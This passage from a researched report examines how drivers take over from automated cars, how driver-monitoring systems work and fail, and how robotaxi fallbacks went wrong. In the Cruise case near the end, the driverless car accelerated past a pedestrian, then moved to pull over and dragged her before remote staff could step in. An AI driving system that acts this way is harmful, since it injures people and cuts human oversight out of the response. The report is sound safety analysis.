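The drivers who took over also handled the car more roughly than people driving by hand. In the 5-second version, their peak acceleration in any direction averaged 6.8 m/s², compared with 2.9 m/s² for the manual drivers. In the 7-second version, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8 m/s². Only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The researchers had kept the next lane empty, but the drivers could not have known that. Three of the drivers given 5 seconds' warning stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the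 hard shoulder.

Averages also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are. In the 7-second group, the standard deviation of the steering times was 1.33 seconds. If the times followed a normal distribution, about one driver in 44 would start steering more than 6.3 seconds after the alarm, with less than 0.7 seconds left. This estimate is rough because the analysis included only 13 people from that group, but a system used by thousands of people will have many drivers that slow.

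### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Drivers can put their hands on the wheel before they know what is around them. In the simulator study *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation responded sooner, especially with reflex-like actions. How well drivers performed after taking over depended more on their spare mental capacity.

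In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) invited 24 people who had slept about four hours the night before to nap in a simulator for up to 20, 40 or 60 minutes while the car drove. When asked to take over, they had 30 seconds to press a button and start driving on a straight, empty road, and they then drove through a town. People woken from the lightest stage of sleep took clearly longer to take over than people who were already awake. After deeper sleep, the delay was smaller and could have been due to chance, but those drivers made more errors afterwards. Their hearts were beating faster, but their brain activity still showed the slow waves of sleep. A system that checks only for a quick button press would have treated them as ready to drive.

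Without time pressure, drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to read a newspaper or watch the system, then take back control when prompted, with no hazard ahead. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at 70 mph, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). The slowest driver would have travelled about 800 metres before taking over, and a car following Regulation 157 could have begun to stop after ten seconds. Drivers reading a newspaper were slower and varied more. In *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers' university, Southampton, advises designers to plan for the whole range rather than the average.

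The longest times don't prove that anyone needed 25 seconds, though, because a driver with no reason to hurry may finish reading a paragraph and adjust the seat before taking over.

### What makes takeovers slower or faster

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover time depended most on how much time people had. Those with more time took longer, so a longer takeover time can be a sign of a safer situation.

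To isolate other influences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Difference between the two conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver holds a device such as a phone or tablet | 1.33 s slower |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic is present | 0.49 s slower |
| Driver does a visual task with hands free | 0.29 s slower |
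| Driver takes over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
| Driver can see the request coming | 0.54 s faster |
| Request includes sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, expected requests and sound come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain than the rest.

A handheld device seems to slow drivers' movements more than their thinking. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers needed more time to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the request to take over. Traffic instead delays the decision, because drivers have to look around before they can choose a safe action. Researchers agree less about mentally demanding tasks that leave the hands free. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, published in 2025, concludes that complex tasks generally lengthen the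 takeover but that the evidence is disputed.

The average of 2.72 seconds is probably too low for safety planning. Studies usually had no takeover time to report for participants who never responded, so their averages left out the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their results can't show how much warning is safe, because crashes depend on the slowest responses. All these figures measure how quickly people acted, not how well, and Gold and colleagues showed that the two can differ greatly.

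### Drivers who watched and still crashed

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied how people take over without an alarm. They ran three experiments with 106 drivers on a Swedish test track. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The Volvo seemed to drive itself very reliably, but a safety driver in the back seat could control it.

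After 30 minutes, the car ahead pulled out of the lane, revealing an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle, although they were looking at it.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video to reconstruct the last seconds before drivers reached an obstacle. Drivers could first see it from a crest in the road, 206 metres and about 11 seconds away. The car ahead then hid it until they were about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, away. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never steered.

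The drivers had received written instructions or classroom training that gave objects in the lane as an example of what the system couldn't handle. But 95% of the 21 drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and all 21 reported high trust in its ability to deal with the obstacle. None of the 26 drivers who reported low trust crashed. Because the drivers answered these questions after the event, a crash may have changed how they remembered their expectations. But drivers with high trust also steered later, at a median of 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for drivers with low trust. These times come from video and don't depend on the drivers' memory, though they can't show that trust caused the delay.

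Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made little difference to how many crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, as did 12 of the 46 without it. The drivers who crashed were mostly looking in the right place, and many could have steered at once, but they didn't believe they needed to.

This experiment therefore fits a copied unsafe manoeuvre better than a takeover-request study does. After an alarm, the driver knows to step in and only has to work out what to do. When a policy has learned to pull out into short gaps, the driver has to notice the approaching car and also realise that the system won't wait for it. If the system has waited at the last hundred junctions, the driver is likely to assume it will wait again, and may spend the only second available for intervening watching for it to respond.

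Copied manoeuvres could be harder for drivers to catch in one respect, because a company can't warn them about an unsafe manoeuvre it hasn't found in its driving policy. Victor and colleagues knew about their system's limit with objects in the lane, so they could warn their drivers about it.

### When the car steers the wrong way

The Volvo failed to act, which is harder for a driver to notice than a swerve. In the one experiment that tested swerves in real traffic, people coped well.

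Witt, Raisch and colleagues, in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, put 20 drivers in a modified BMW on a highway near Phoenix, Arizona. The drivers could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat twice made the car drift towards the hard shoulder, once with an urgent warning and once without. The 18 drivers with usable video reacted in 0.42 to 1.44 seconds. Reactions were slower without a warning, but every driver steered back before the safety driver had to step in.

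An independent research institute ran the test drives, and BMW staff wrote up the results. The safety driver triggered the fault only when the participant was attentive and the shoulder was clear. The drives showed that an alert person can correct a sudden drift, but the researchers deliberately did not study how often people are alert.

Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better...*, measured much slower responses. In their experiment, the system malfunctioned without detecting the fault. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, and those with their hands off after 8.5 seconds. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car drifted across the lane boundary, so their slower responses still came in time. The contrast with the Swedish obstacle test is plausible, because drivers can feel a steering fault through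 the wheel but have to see a garbage bag 60 metres ahead.

In towns, automation seems to delay the response more than the first glance. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people drove through a simulated town at 30 mph, by hand and with Level 2 automation. In one event, an oncoming car with its indicator on turned across the driver's path. Drivers looked at the car equally early in both conditions, but they reacted 1.64 seconds before it became a hazard when driving by hand and only 0.59 seconds before with automation. They also reacted later with automation to pedestrians who stepped into the road. Misplaced trust is a less likely explanation, because the drivers had been told that the system could not detect any hazards. People driving by hand ease off as a precaution, whereas people supervising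 automation have to decide to take over while the car is still driving correctly.

### Two cars 60 metres apart

Suppose two cars approach each other on a town road, each at 50 km/h. One is driving itself under its driver's supervision, and it enters the opposing lane when the cars are 60 metres apart. Each covers 13.9 metres a second, so the gap closes at 27.8 metres a second and they meet after 60 / 27.8 = 2.16 seconds.

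Steering out of the way also takes time. A car that has to move 2 metres sideways and can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² needs √(2 × 2 / 4) = 1.0 second. This leaves the supervising driver about 1.2 of the 2.16 seconds to start steering. The table compares the full 2.16 seconds with measured response times.

| Who responded | Time to first response | Time left before the cars meet |
|---|---|---|
| Witt and colleagues: fastest attentive driver | 0.42 s | 1.74 s |
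| Gold and colleagues: average when driving by hand | 1.23 s | 0.93 s |
| Witt and colleagues: slowest attentive driver | 1.44 s | 0.72 s |
| Gold and colleagues: average first braking after a 5-second warning | 2.06 s | 0.10 s |
| Zhang and colleagues: average for Level 2 | 2.14 s | 0.02 s |
| Zhang and colleagues: average with no takeover request | 2.40 s | None |
| Hussain and colleagues: average with hands on the wheel | 3.7 s | None |
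| Hussain and colleagues: average with hands off the wheel | 8.5 s | None |

Only the fastest driver in the table would have the full second needed to steer back. But these experiments differed in urgency, and people tend to take longer when they have more time, so the averages from Zhang and colleagues and from Hussain and colleagues are probably longer than drivers would take with another car coming straight at them.

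An alert driver may also have more time than the 2.16 seconds, which are counted from when the car enters the other lane. Witt and colleagues timed their drivers from when the car first moved sideways. If the car takes half a second to reach the other lane, even their slowest driver would have 1.22 seconds left, just enough to steer back.

That margin shrinks if the driver hesitates. A highway car that drifts towards the shoulder is obviously wrong, but a car that moves into the opposing lane in a town may be correctly passing a parked van. High-trust drivers in the Swedish experiment steered about 0.8 seconds later than low-trust drivers. The same delay here would leave the slowest driver with 0.4 seconds. NHTSA raised this problem in PE25012, where some of the reports of cars entering opposing lanes described moves made with little notice.

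The other driver can help by braking too. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, each car needs 12.1 metres to stop after the brakes take effect. That leaves each driver 17.9 metres in which to react, so both have to react within 1.3 seconds, without an alarm.

A takeover request would help little in this case, even if the policy could detect its own mistake. The ten seconds that Regulation 157 allows would have to start when the cars were about 280 metres apart, long before the policy selected the manoeuvre across the line.

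### Rare failures and poor supervision

People find it hard to watch for something that almost never happens. If a car makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and its owner drives 30 miles a day, the owner sees one about every three days and has good reason to stay ready. If the error comes every 10,000 miles, the owner sees one about every 11 months. Victor and colleagues call it an irony of automation that drivers pay less attention to a better system and become less able to take over from it.

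The number of errors that get past the driver depends on both parts:

uncaught errors per mile = errors per mile × share of errors the driver fails to catch

Suppose a car errs once every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 2% of the errors, so one error gets through every 50,000 miles. The company then makes the software ten times better, and the driver becomes complacent and misses 10%. One error now gets through every 100,000 miles, which is still an improvement. If the driver instead missed 28%, the share who crashed on the Swedish test track, one would get through about every 36,000 miles, and the better software would have made the car more dangerous. A driver who starts by missing 2% can get at most 50 times worse, so software that improves by more than that must reduce the number of uncaught errors.

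The experiments support parts of this argument. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Greenlee and others in which drivers pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall performance was similar with and without Level 2 automation, but it declined more with automation as the drive went on. Drivers raised more false alarms and became worse at telling dangerous events from harmless ones.

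People may also fail to notice the decline in themselves. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator study at Macquarie University in which participants drove about six kilometres with and without automation. They rated their awareness of the situation higher with automation, yet the car travelled further before they reacted to hazards.

None of these experiments compared a car that fails often with one that fails rarely over months of driving. There is good evidence that attention falls during a long drive, but the share of errors that drivers would miss after a year without any is unknown. The calculation above therefore shows how a better system could become more dangerous, but it does not show that this has happened with any car on the road.

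### Do experienced users adapt?

There is some evidence that experienced users understand their responsibility for the driving better than newcomers do. Of the 20 BMW drivers in Arizona, eight used Level 2 systems several times a month and 12 had never used one. In interviews after the drive, seven of 11 newcomers said that the system was responsible for the driving, but only one of seven experienced users did. Owners who have seen their car brake for shadows or lose the lane may have learned its limits better than they could have from a manual. If so, experiments that put novices in unfamiliar cars would overstate the danger.

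Elsewhere in the interviews, two of the seven experienced users thought they didn't have to watch the road constantly, as did two of the 11 newcomers. Experience made no significant difference to reaction times. Even the drivers who wrongly thought the system was responsible grabbed the wheel quickly when the car drifted, which suggests that a false belief does less harm when the error is easy to feel. With groups this small, one different answer would noticeably change the comparison. People who keep using a system may also have been more comfortable with it from the start.

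Zhang and colleagues found that people were one second faster at their second takeover, which is stronger evidence that they learn. But participants usually had their second takeover in the same session or soon after, when they knew what the alarm sounded like and that another might come. An owner who last took over in an emergency eight months ago may have lost much of that advantage.

Practice with harmless events can also teach people not to react. Lee and colleagues included pedestrians who walked towards the road and stopped at the kerb. As the drives went on, participants became less likely to react to pedestrians approaching from the left. This could be chance, since the researchers found few other effects of practice. But it is also what one would expect from people whose car had dealt with every previous pedestrian.

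In interviews quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, owners gave mixed accounts of inattention. One said it had been a problem when the car was new. Another still sometimes forgot to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and told the driver to take over.

### What an hour in a simulator leaves out

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. A simulated crash hurts nobody, so participants may take more risks or respond less urgently. They also know that researchers are watching and that something will probably happen. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), an experiment at Delft University of Technology, participants went through nine takeovers with 7 seconds' warning, each within a minute of switching on the automation. This design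 is good for comparing traffic densities and side tasks because each person tries every combination, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how drivers respond after months without a takeover request.

The side tasks are artificial too. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, also from 2025, points out that researchers often choose memory tests and visual tracking because they are easy to control, while real drivers browse social media or make calls. A person may be more reluctant to abandon a message than a memory test. The accident consultancy Visual Expert summarises a similar objection by De Winter, Stanton and Eisma, who argued in 2021 that most tests are too short for drivers to become bored or develop misplaced trust. Long-term users could also lose driving skill through lack of practice, which a one-hour session cannot detect.

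Records from real cars avoid some of these problems. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2026 review, reports 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with an average takeover time of about 1.1 seconds. However, the manufacturers' records may come largely from trained test drivers who are paid to expect failures, in which case the average would not apply to ordinary owners.

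A better test would follow the same owners from the week they bought the car and stage one unexpected error after several months, with a safety driver on board as in Arizona. Each owner could be tested only once, because after the first error they would expect another.

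## Evidence on driver monitoring

People are poor at watching for rare errors, so carmakers fit Level 2 cars with sensors that monitor the driver and trigger a warning when attention seems to lapse. A warning can interrupt a driver who has been looking at a phone for several seconds, but it is much less useful against an unsafe manoeuvre copied from human driving, which can be over before the system would issue a warning.

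### What the sensors measure

The older method relies on a torque sensor in the steering column, which measures the turning force on the wheel. The sensor may miss a driver who holds the wheel lightly on a straight road, and it can't detect where the driver is looking. Before a Tesla crashed in Williston, Florida, in 2016, its Autopilot system had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected force on the wheel for 25 seconds in total, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Some cars instead have touch sensors in the rim, which can detect a resting hand but not where the driver is looking.

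A camera facing the driver estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. Fitzharris, Lenné and colleagues explain in *Safety Use Case Analysis and Likely Benefits of DMS* that the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the head, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. Software that tracked only the head would miss a lizard glance at the central screen. The same camera can time how long the eyelids stay shut. Euro NCAP counts a closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep, and treats a driver whose eyes have been closed for six seconds as unresponsive.

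None of these signals measures what the driver has understood. On the Swedish test track, 21 drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, most of them because they expected the car to avoid it. A gaze camera would probably have classed them as attentive.

### From the first warning to a stop

The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E has BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system that works on mapped motorways. If the driver looks away, the car waits 5 seconds before showing a message and sounding a chime. At 70 mph, it covers 156 metres in that time. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the message comes first and the chime follows 3 seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning the driver can feel. Finally, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines.

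Looking at the road for just 0.2 seconds normally resets the 5-second timer, a detail that turned out to matter in a fatal crash.

In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, reports timing a similar sequence in a Lexus. The warnings began after 4 seconds and the emergency slowdown after 16, by which point a car at 70 mph would have travelled 500 metres. To meet all of IIHS's emergency requirements, a car must start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help, and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive. Of the 14 systems tested, only General Motors' met them all, and three took no emergency action.

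### How the safeguards rate

IIHS rated one of the 14 systems acceptable overall, two marginal and 11 poor. The table gives its published grades for five of them.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal |
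| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |

No system earned a good grade from IIHS for driver monitoring, though Ford's two systems came closest. Ford's BlueCruise was rated poor overall, partly because drivers could use it with other safety features switched off. The grades measure system design, not crash rates, and some are out of date. Tesla, for instance, has changed its software since IIHS tested it.

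European requirements are stricter about timing. Since July 2026, EU law has required every new car to warn a driver who looks down for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or for more than 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol, voluntary but necessary for a five-star rating, limits a single long look away from the road to 3 to 4 seconds. It also requires a response once repeated short glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. According to the NTSB, only a 2-second look at the road resets that count.

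These rules were written mainly for ordinary driving. *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, by the British transport research company TRL, notes that the rules are not specifically intended for assessing Level 3 cars. It also found no industry standard for checking how well monitoring works on real roads.

### Glances and phones on real roads

Researchers have also recorded people using Level 2 systems in everyday traffic. In studies that NTSB reviews, Reagan and colleagues at IIHS found that drivers handled phones and in-car screens more with the automation on than when driving by hand. Morando and colleagues at MIT found that drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with it on. Part of the difference may arise because people choose to switch the system on during easy stretches of motorway, where they would be more distracted anyway.

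Reagan's group also compared two generations of one carmaker's system. The newer one steered for longer without interruption, and its drivers engaged in other activities considerably more. This supports the idea that people pay less attention to a better system, though it doesn't show whether they crashed more.

Warnings can become routine. In another IIHS study, by Mueller and colleagues, drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Some of these drivers were presumably still watching the road, but a driver who hears the same alert 20 times an hour has little reason to treat the next one as urgent.

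Steering design may help keep drivers engaged where warnings don't. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers take a more active role when they can steer a little within the lane without switching off the automation.

### False alarms

Good figures on false alarms are scarce. *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports a survey of 3,475 owners of cars with a camera that monitors the driver whether or not automation is on. Among those who used it, 97% had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days and 28% had received ten or more. Twelve per cent said they had never been distracted when an alert came, and 9% thought the system had failed to warn them when it should have.

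Owners were not always right to consider an alert false. When asked what they had been doing during such alerts, 52% mentioned changing lanes, which is a fair complaint, but 37% had been adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls. Drowsiness alerts did worse. Of the owners who had received one, 81% said it had come at least once when they weren't drowsy, and 12% said it had come when they were about to fall asleep.

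Only 4% of the owners surveyed had turned the system off in their personal settings, mostly because it gave too many alerts or annoyed them. These results may make the system look better than it is, because only 1.7% of the owners invited completed the survey.

### Mountain View and Tempe

Two fatal crashes in March 2018 made driver monitoring a public issue. In Mountain View, California, a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane and into a highway barrier while its driver was playing a game on a phone. The car monitored the driver only by measuring force on the steering wheel. After the earlier Williston crash, the NTSB had asked six carmakers to find a better method. By 2026, it considered five of their responses acceptable.

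An Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, a paid employee, had been streaming a television programme on a phone. Uber had a camera pointed at the driver, but it only made recordings, which could help establish what happened but could not alert a distracted driver. The NTSB found that managers rarely reviewed them.

### The BlueCruise crashes

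By 2024, Ford's cars had the kind of gaze camera that critics of torque sensors had wanted. On 24 February that year, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because false detections could make it brake for signs or bridges. The Mach-E's driver was therefore the main safeguard, and he had a clear view of the Honda's position for about 12 seconds.

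The monitoring system warned him 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. The car's records then give his last 5 seconds almost exactly:

- navigation screen for 1.4 seconds, road for 0.4
- screen for 1.6 seconds, road for 0.4
- screen for 1 second, road for 0.2

The driver looked at the screen for four of the five seconds, but the system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, because each brief look at the road reset its timer.

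Euro NCAP's rule on repeated glances might have caught this. Each of the two warnings meant that he had looked away for at least 5 seconds, so his total would have reached 10 seconds by the second warning unless he had looked at the road for 2 seconds in between. In that case, the count would have restarted and might have reached 10 seconds only in the last few seconds, or not at all. A longer reset time might have helped more, because glances of 0.4 seconds would no longer have reset the system's timer.

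Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and killed both drivers. This time the camera recorded the driver looking ahead throughout the last 5 seconds, but a still image showed what looked like a phone in her hand. When NTSB tested a similar car, its software could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. NTSB also estimated the driver's blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit, and Ford had not designed the monitoring system to detect impairment.

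The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. It asked NHTSA to require monitoring that counts accumulated glances and recognises objects in the line of sight. NHTSA is still at the research stage. National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) describes the agency's plan for a prototype that combines data about the driver with data from outside the car.

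### Tesla's recall of two million cars

In December 2023, after an investigation of roughly 1,000 crashes, Tesla recalled every US car with any version of Autopilot because the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse (recall 23V-838). Tesla responded with a software update that added more checks on the driver. As a final sanction, the update suspends drivers from Autosteer if they repeatedly fail to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility", according to wording quoted by Teslarati.

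NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, had the remedy by the end of 2025. This figure doesn't measure whether the remedy worked, and NHTSA opened a second investigation, RQ24009, in April 2024 to find out. According to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*, one concern was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could reverse that part.

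By May 2024, NHTSA knew of at least 20 crashes in cars that had received Tesla's Autopilot recall update. It had also tested cars with the cabin camera obscured and found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The test is stronger evidence than the crash count, because a crash rate can't be calculated without mileage. It is unclear whether NHTSA has since reached a conclusion.

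Tesla meanwhile moved towards looser monitoring. In early December 2025, Elon Musk said on X that the current version of FSD would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. He offered no safety data, and most US states ban texting at the wheel regardless of what the software allows. Adjusting warnings to traffic is reasonable, but light traffic is not a reliable sign that looking away is safe. The road in San Antonio was nearly empty, and the NTSB thought this had made drivers less likely to expect a stopped car.

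### Does monitoring reduce crashes?

The studies published in 2025 and 2026 don't settle this. HLDI, an insurance data institute affiliated with IIHS, comes closest to using crash records in *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025). Mazdas with a package of automatic braking and lane-keeping features had 16% fewer collision claims than cars without it. Those that also had an attention alert had 13% fewer, so the alert brought no visible benefit. But this alert infers fatigue from the car's movements and a camera facing the road, and it starts working only after about 20 minutes at higher speeds. The result is therefore weak evidence about cameras that watch the driver's eyes.

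Fitzharris and colleagues found distraction of the kinds Euro NCAP targets in 21.6% of serious-injury crashes, and drowsiness in 25.4%. They calculated that driver monitoring would be highly cost-effective, but they had to assume how many of those crashes it would prevent. One of them works for Seeing Machines, which makes monitoring systems.

Smart Eye and Greater Than, two other companies with products to sell, studied fleet drivers and measured a risk score rather than crashes. Automotive World's *Smart Eye and Greater Than reveal the extent to which ADDW alerts* reports that a distraction alert cut estimated crash risk by about 10%, and that the effect was generally gone after two minutes. If a driver received an alert every 20 minutes and the full 10% reduction lasted two minutes, the average reduction over the drive would be 1%. The benefit could be larger if alerts come at the most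 dangerous moments.

Better evidence may come from trucking. Truck Driver News' *ATRI Launches New Driver-Facing Cameras Study, Seeks Fleet Data* describes a project that collected crash records from before and after fleets installed cameras, with a July 2026 deadline for data. But professional drivers whose employers can review the footage may respond differently from car owners.

For private cars, much of the necessary data doesn't exist. US rules don't require carmakers to record what a Level 2 system or its driver monitoring was doing before a crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. Tesla, whose cars report many crashes automatically, accounts for about 85% of the Level 2 crash reports in NHTSA's database. Comparing brands by report counts would therefore mostly show how well they collect data.

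### When an attentive driver has no time

The San Antonio driver had 12 seconds to see the Honda, so a system that got him to watch the road could well have saved a life. Many copied manoeuvres leave the driver much less time. When a car rolls through a stop sign, the driver may have less than half a second between the first sign of the error and the moment the car reaches the line. In the example where two cars meet 2.16 seconds after one enters the opposing lane, even a warning set to sound after 3 seconds of looking away would come too late for a driver who looked down just as the manoeuvre began.

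Monitoring can still help by making it more likely that the driver is already watching. Let *d* be the share of errors that occur while the driver is looking away, and *m* the share that even an attentive driver can't stop in time. If a driver who is looking away catches none, the share of errors that nobody stops is

*d* + (1 − *d*) × *m*

Suppose monitoring halves *d*, the chance that the driver is inattentive, from 20% to 10%. If an attentive driver misses 5% of slow errors (*m* = 5%), the share that nobody stops falls from 24% to 14.5%, a reduction of about 40%. If an attentive driver misses 50% of sudden errors (*m* = 50%), the share falls only from 60% to 55%, and even perfect attention would leave it at 50%.

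Euro NCAP requires the car to make its collision warnings, emergency braking or lane support more sensitive when the camera detects a distracted driver, so that they act sooner. This should help with a stopped car ahead. It helps less when the driving policy itself produces the dangerous manoeuvre, unless the emergency system detects the danger independently and can brake in time.

The real values of *d* and *m* are unknown for any car on sale, but Tesla holds data that could narrow them down. In its December 2025 letter to Tesla about FSD's traffic violations, NHTSA asked whether an alert had sounded before each violation and, if so, how long before. For the crashes, it also asked whether the system had classed the driver as attentive. If most of those drivers were watching and had no warning, stricter monitoring would have prevented few of the crashes.

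## Incidents in which cars stopped themselves or asked for remote help

A robotaxi has no driver, so when it fails or meets a situation it can't handle, it can perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre by itself or get help from a person in an office, who may be on another continent. Incident reports describe in detail how these fallbacks fail, but they leave out the many times a car pulled over without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

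### Where to stop

| Manoeuvre | Main hazard | What the car must still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Other vehicles run into it or swerve round it; it may block an ambulance | Brake, and preferably steer along the lane |
| Stop on the shoulder or at the kerb | It may hit somebody while it moves over | Steer and accelerate; detect traffic behind, free space ahead and anyone close to the car |
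| Continue to a safer place | A faulty system drives for longer | Nearly everything that ordinary driving requires |

Stopping in the lane requires the least from the car, so it may be the only choice after a severe failure, but it is dangerous on a fast road. Suppose a driver at 110 km/h in fog first sees the stopped car from 80 metres away, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The driver would need 124 metres to stop and would hit the car at about 82 km/h.

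Driving on to the next exit avoids this and makes sense if the fault is small, such as one dirty camera out of several. But the car then has to correctly detect which of its parts still work, using some of those same parts.

Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk. Another stopping place might well have been safer.

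### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

Koopman reconstructs the best-documented failure of such a manoeuvre from two investigation reports commissioned by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

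The Cruise car accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian was in its lane, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. A learned model had predicted that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Many people also drive the way the car did, but Koopman gives no evidence that it learned this from them.

The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

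| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its collision detector registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car sets off again to pull over |
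| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. It was travelling at 18.4 mph at that moment, and stopping from that speed in 21.5 feet takes a deceleration of about 5.2 m/s², or somewhat more if the brakes need time to respond. Car brakes can achieve this on a dry road.

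The software misread the collision because it had been losing track of the woman since the Nissan hit her, and because the car's own body hid much of her from its lidar when she was close to the bumper. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent found the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

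As the car moved to clear the lane, it dragged the woman underneath it about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Clearing the lane would have been reasonable after a scrape along the side. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified them as a person's. The car might have gone on for up to 100 feet if her body had not made a wheel spin.

The remote staff had no chance to prevent this, because the car waited only a twentieth of a second before it moved again. Koopman suspects that public anger over stalled Cruise cars blocking streets had pushed the company towards clearing the road quickly. He argues that after any collision, a brief wait for remote help is worth the disruption. The staff saw and heard what had happened, but there is no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

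Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The company said in its recall filing, which NHTSA quotes, that its cars might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after a collision. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old girl ran out between queuing cars near a school, into the path of a Waymo travelling at 17 mph. The car braked but hit her, then stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. The girl reported minor injuries.

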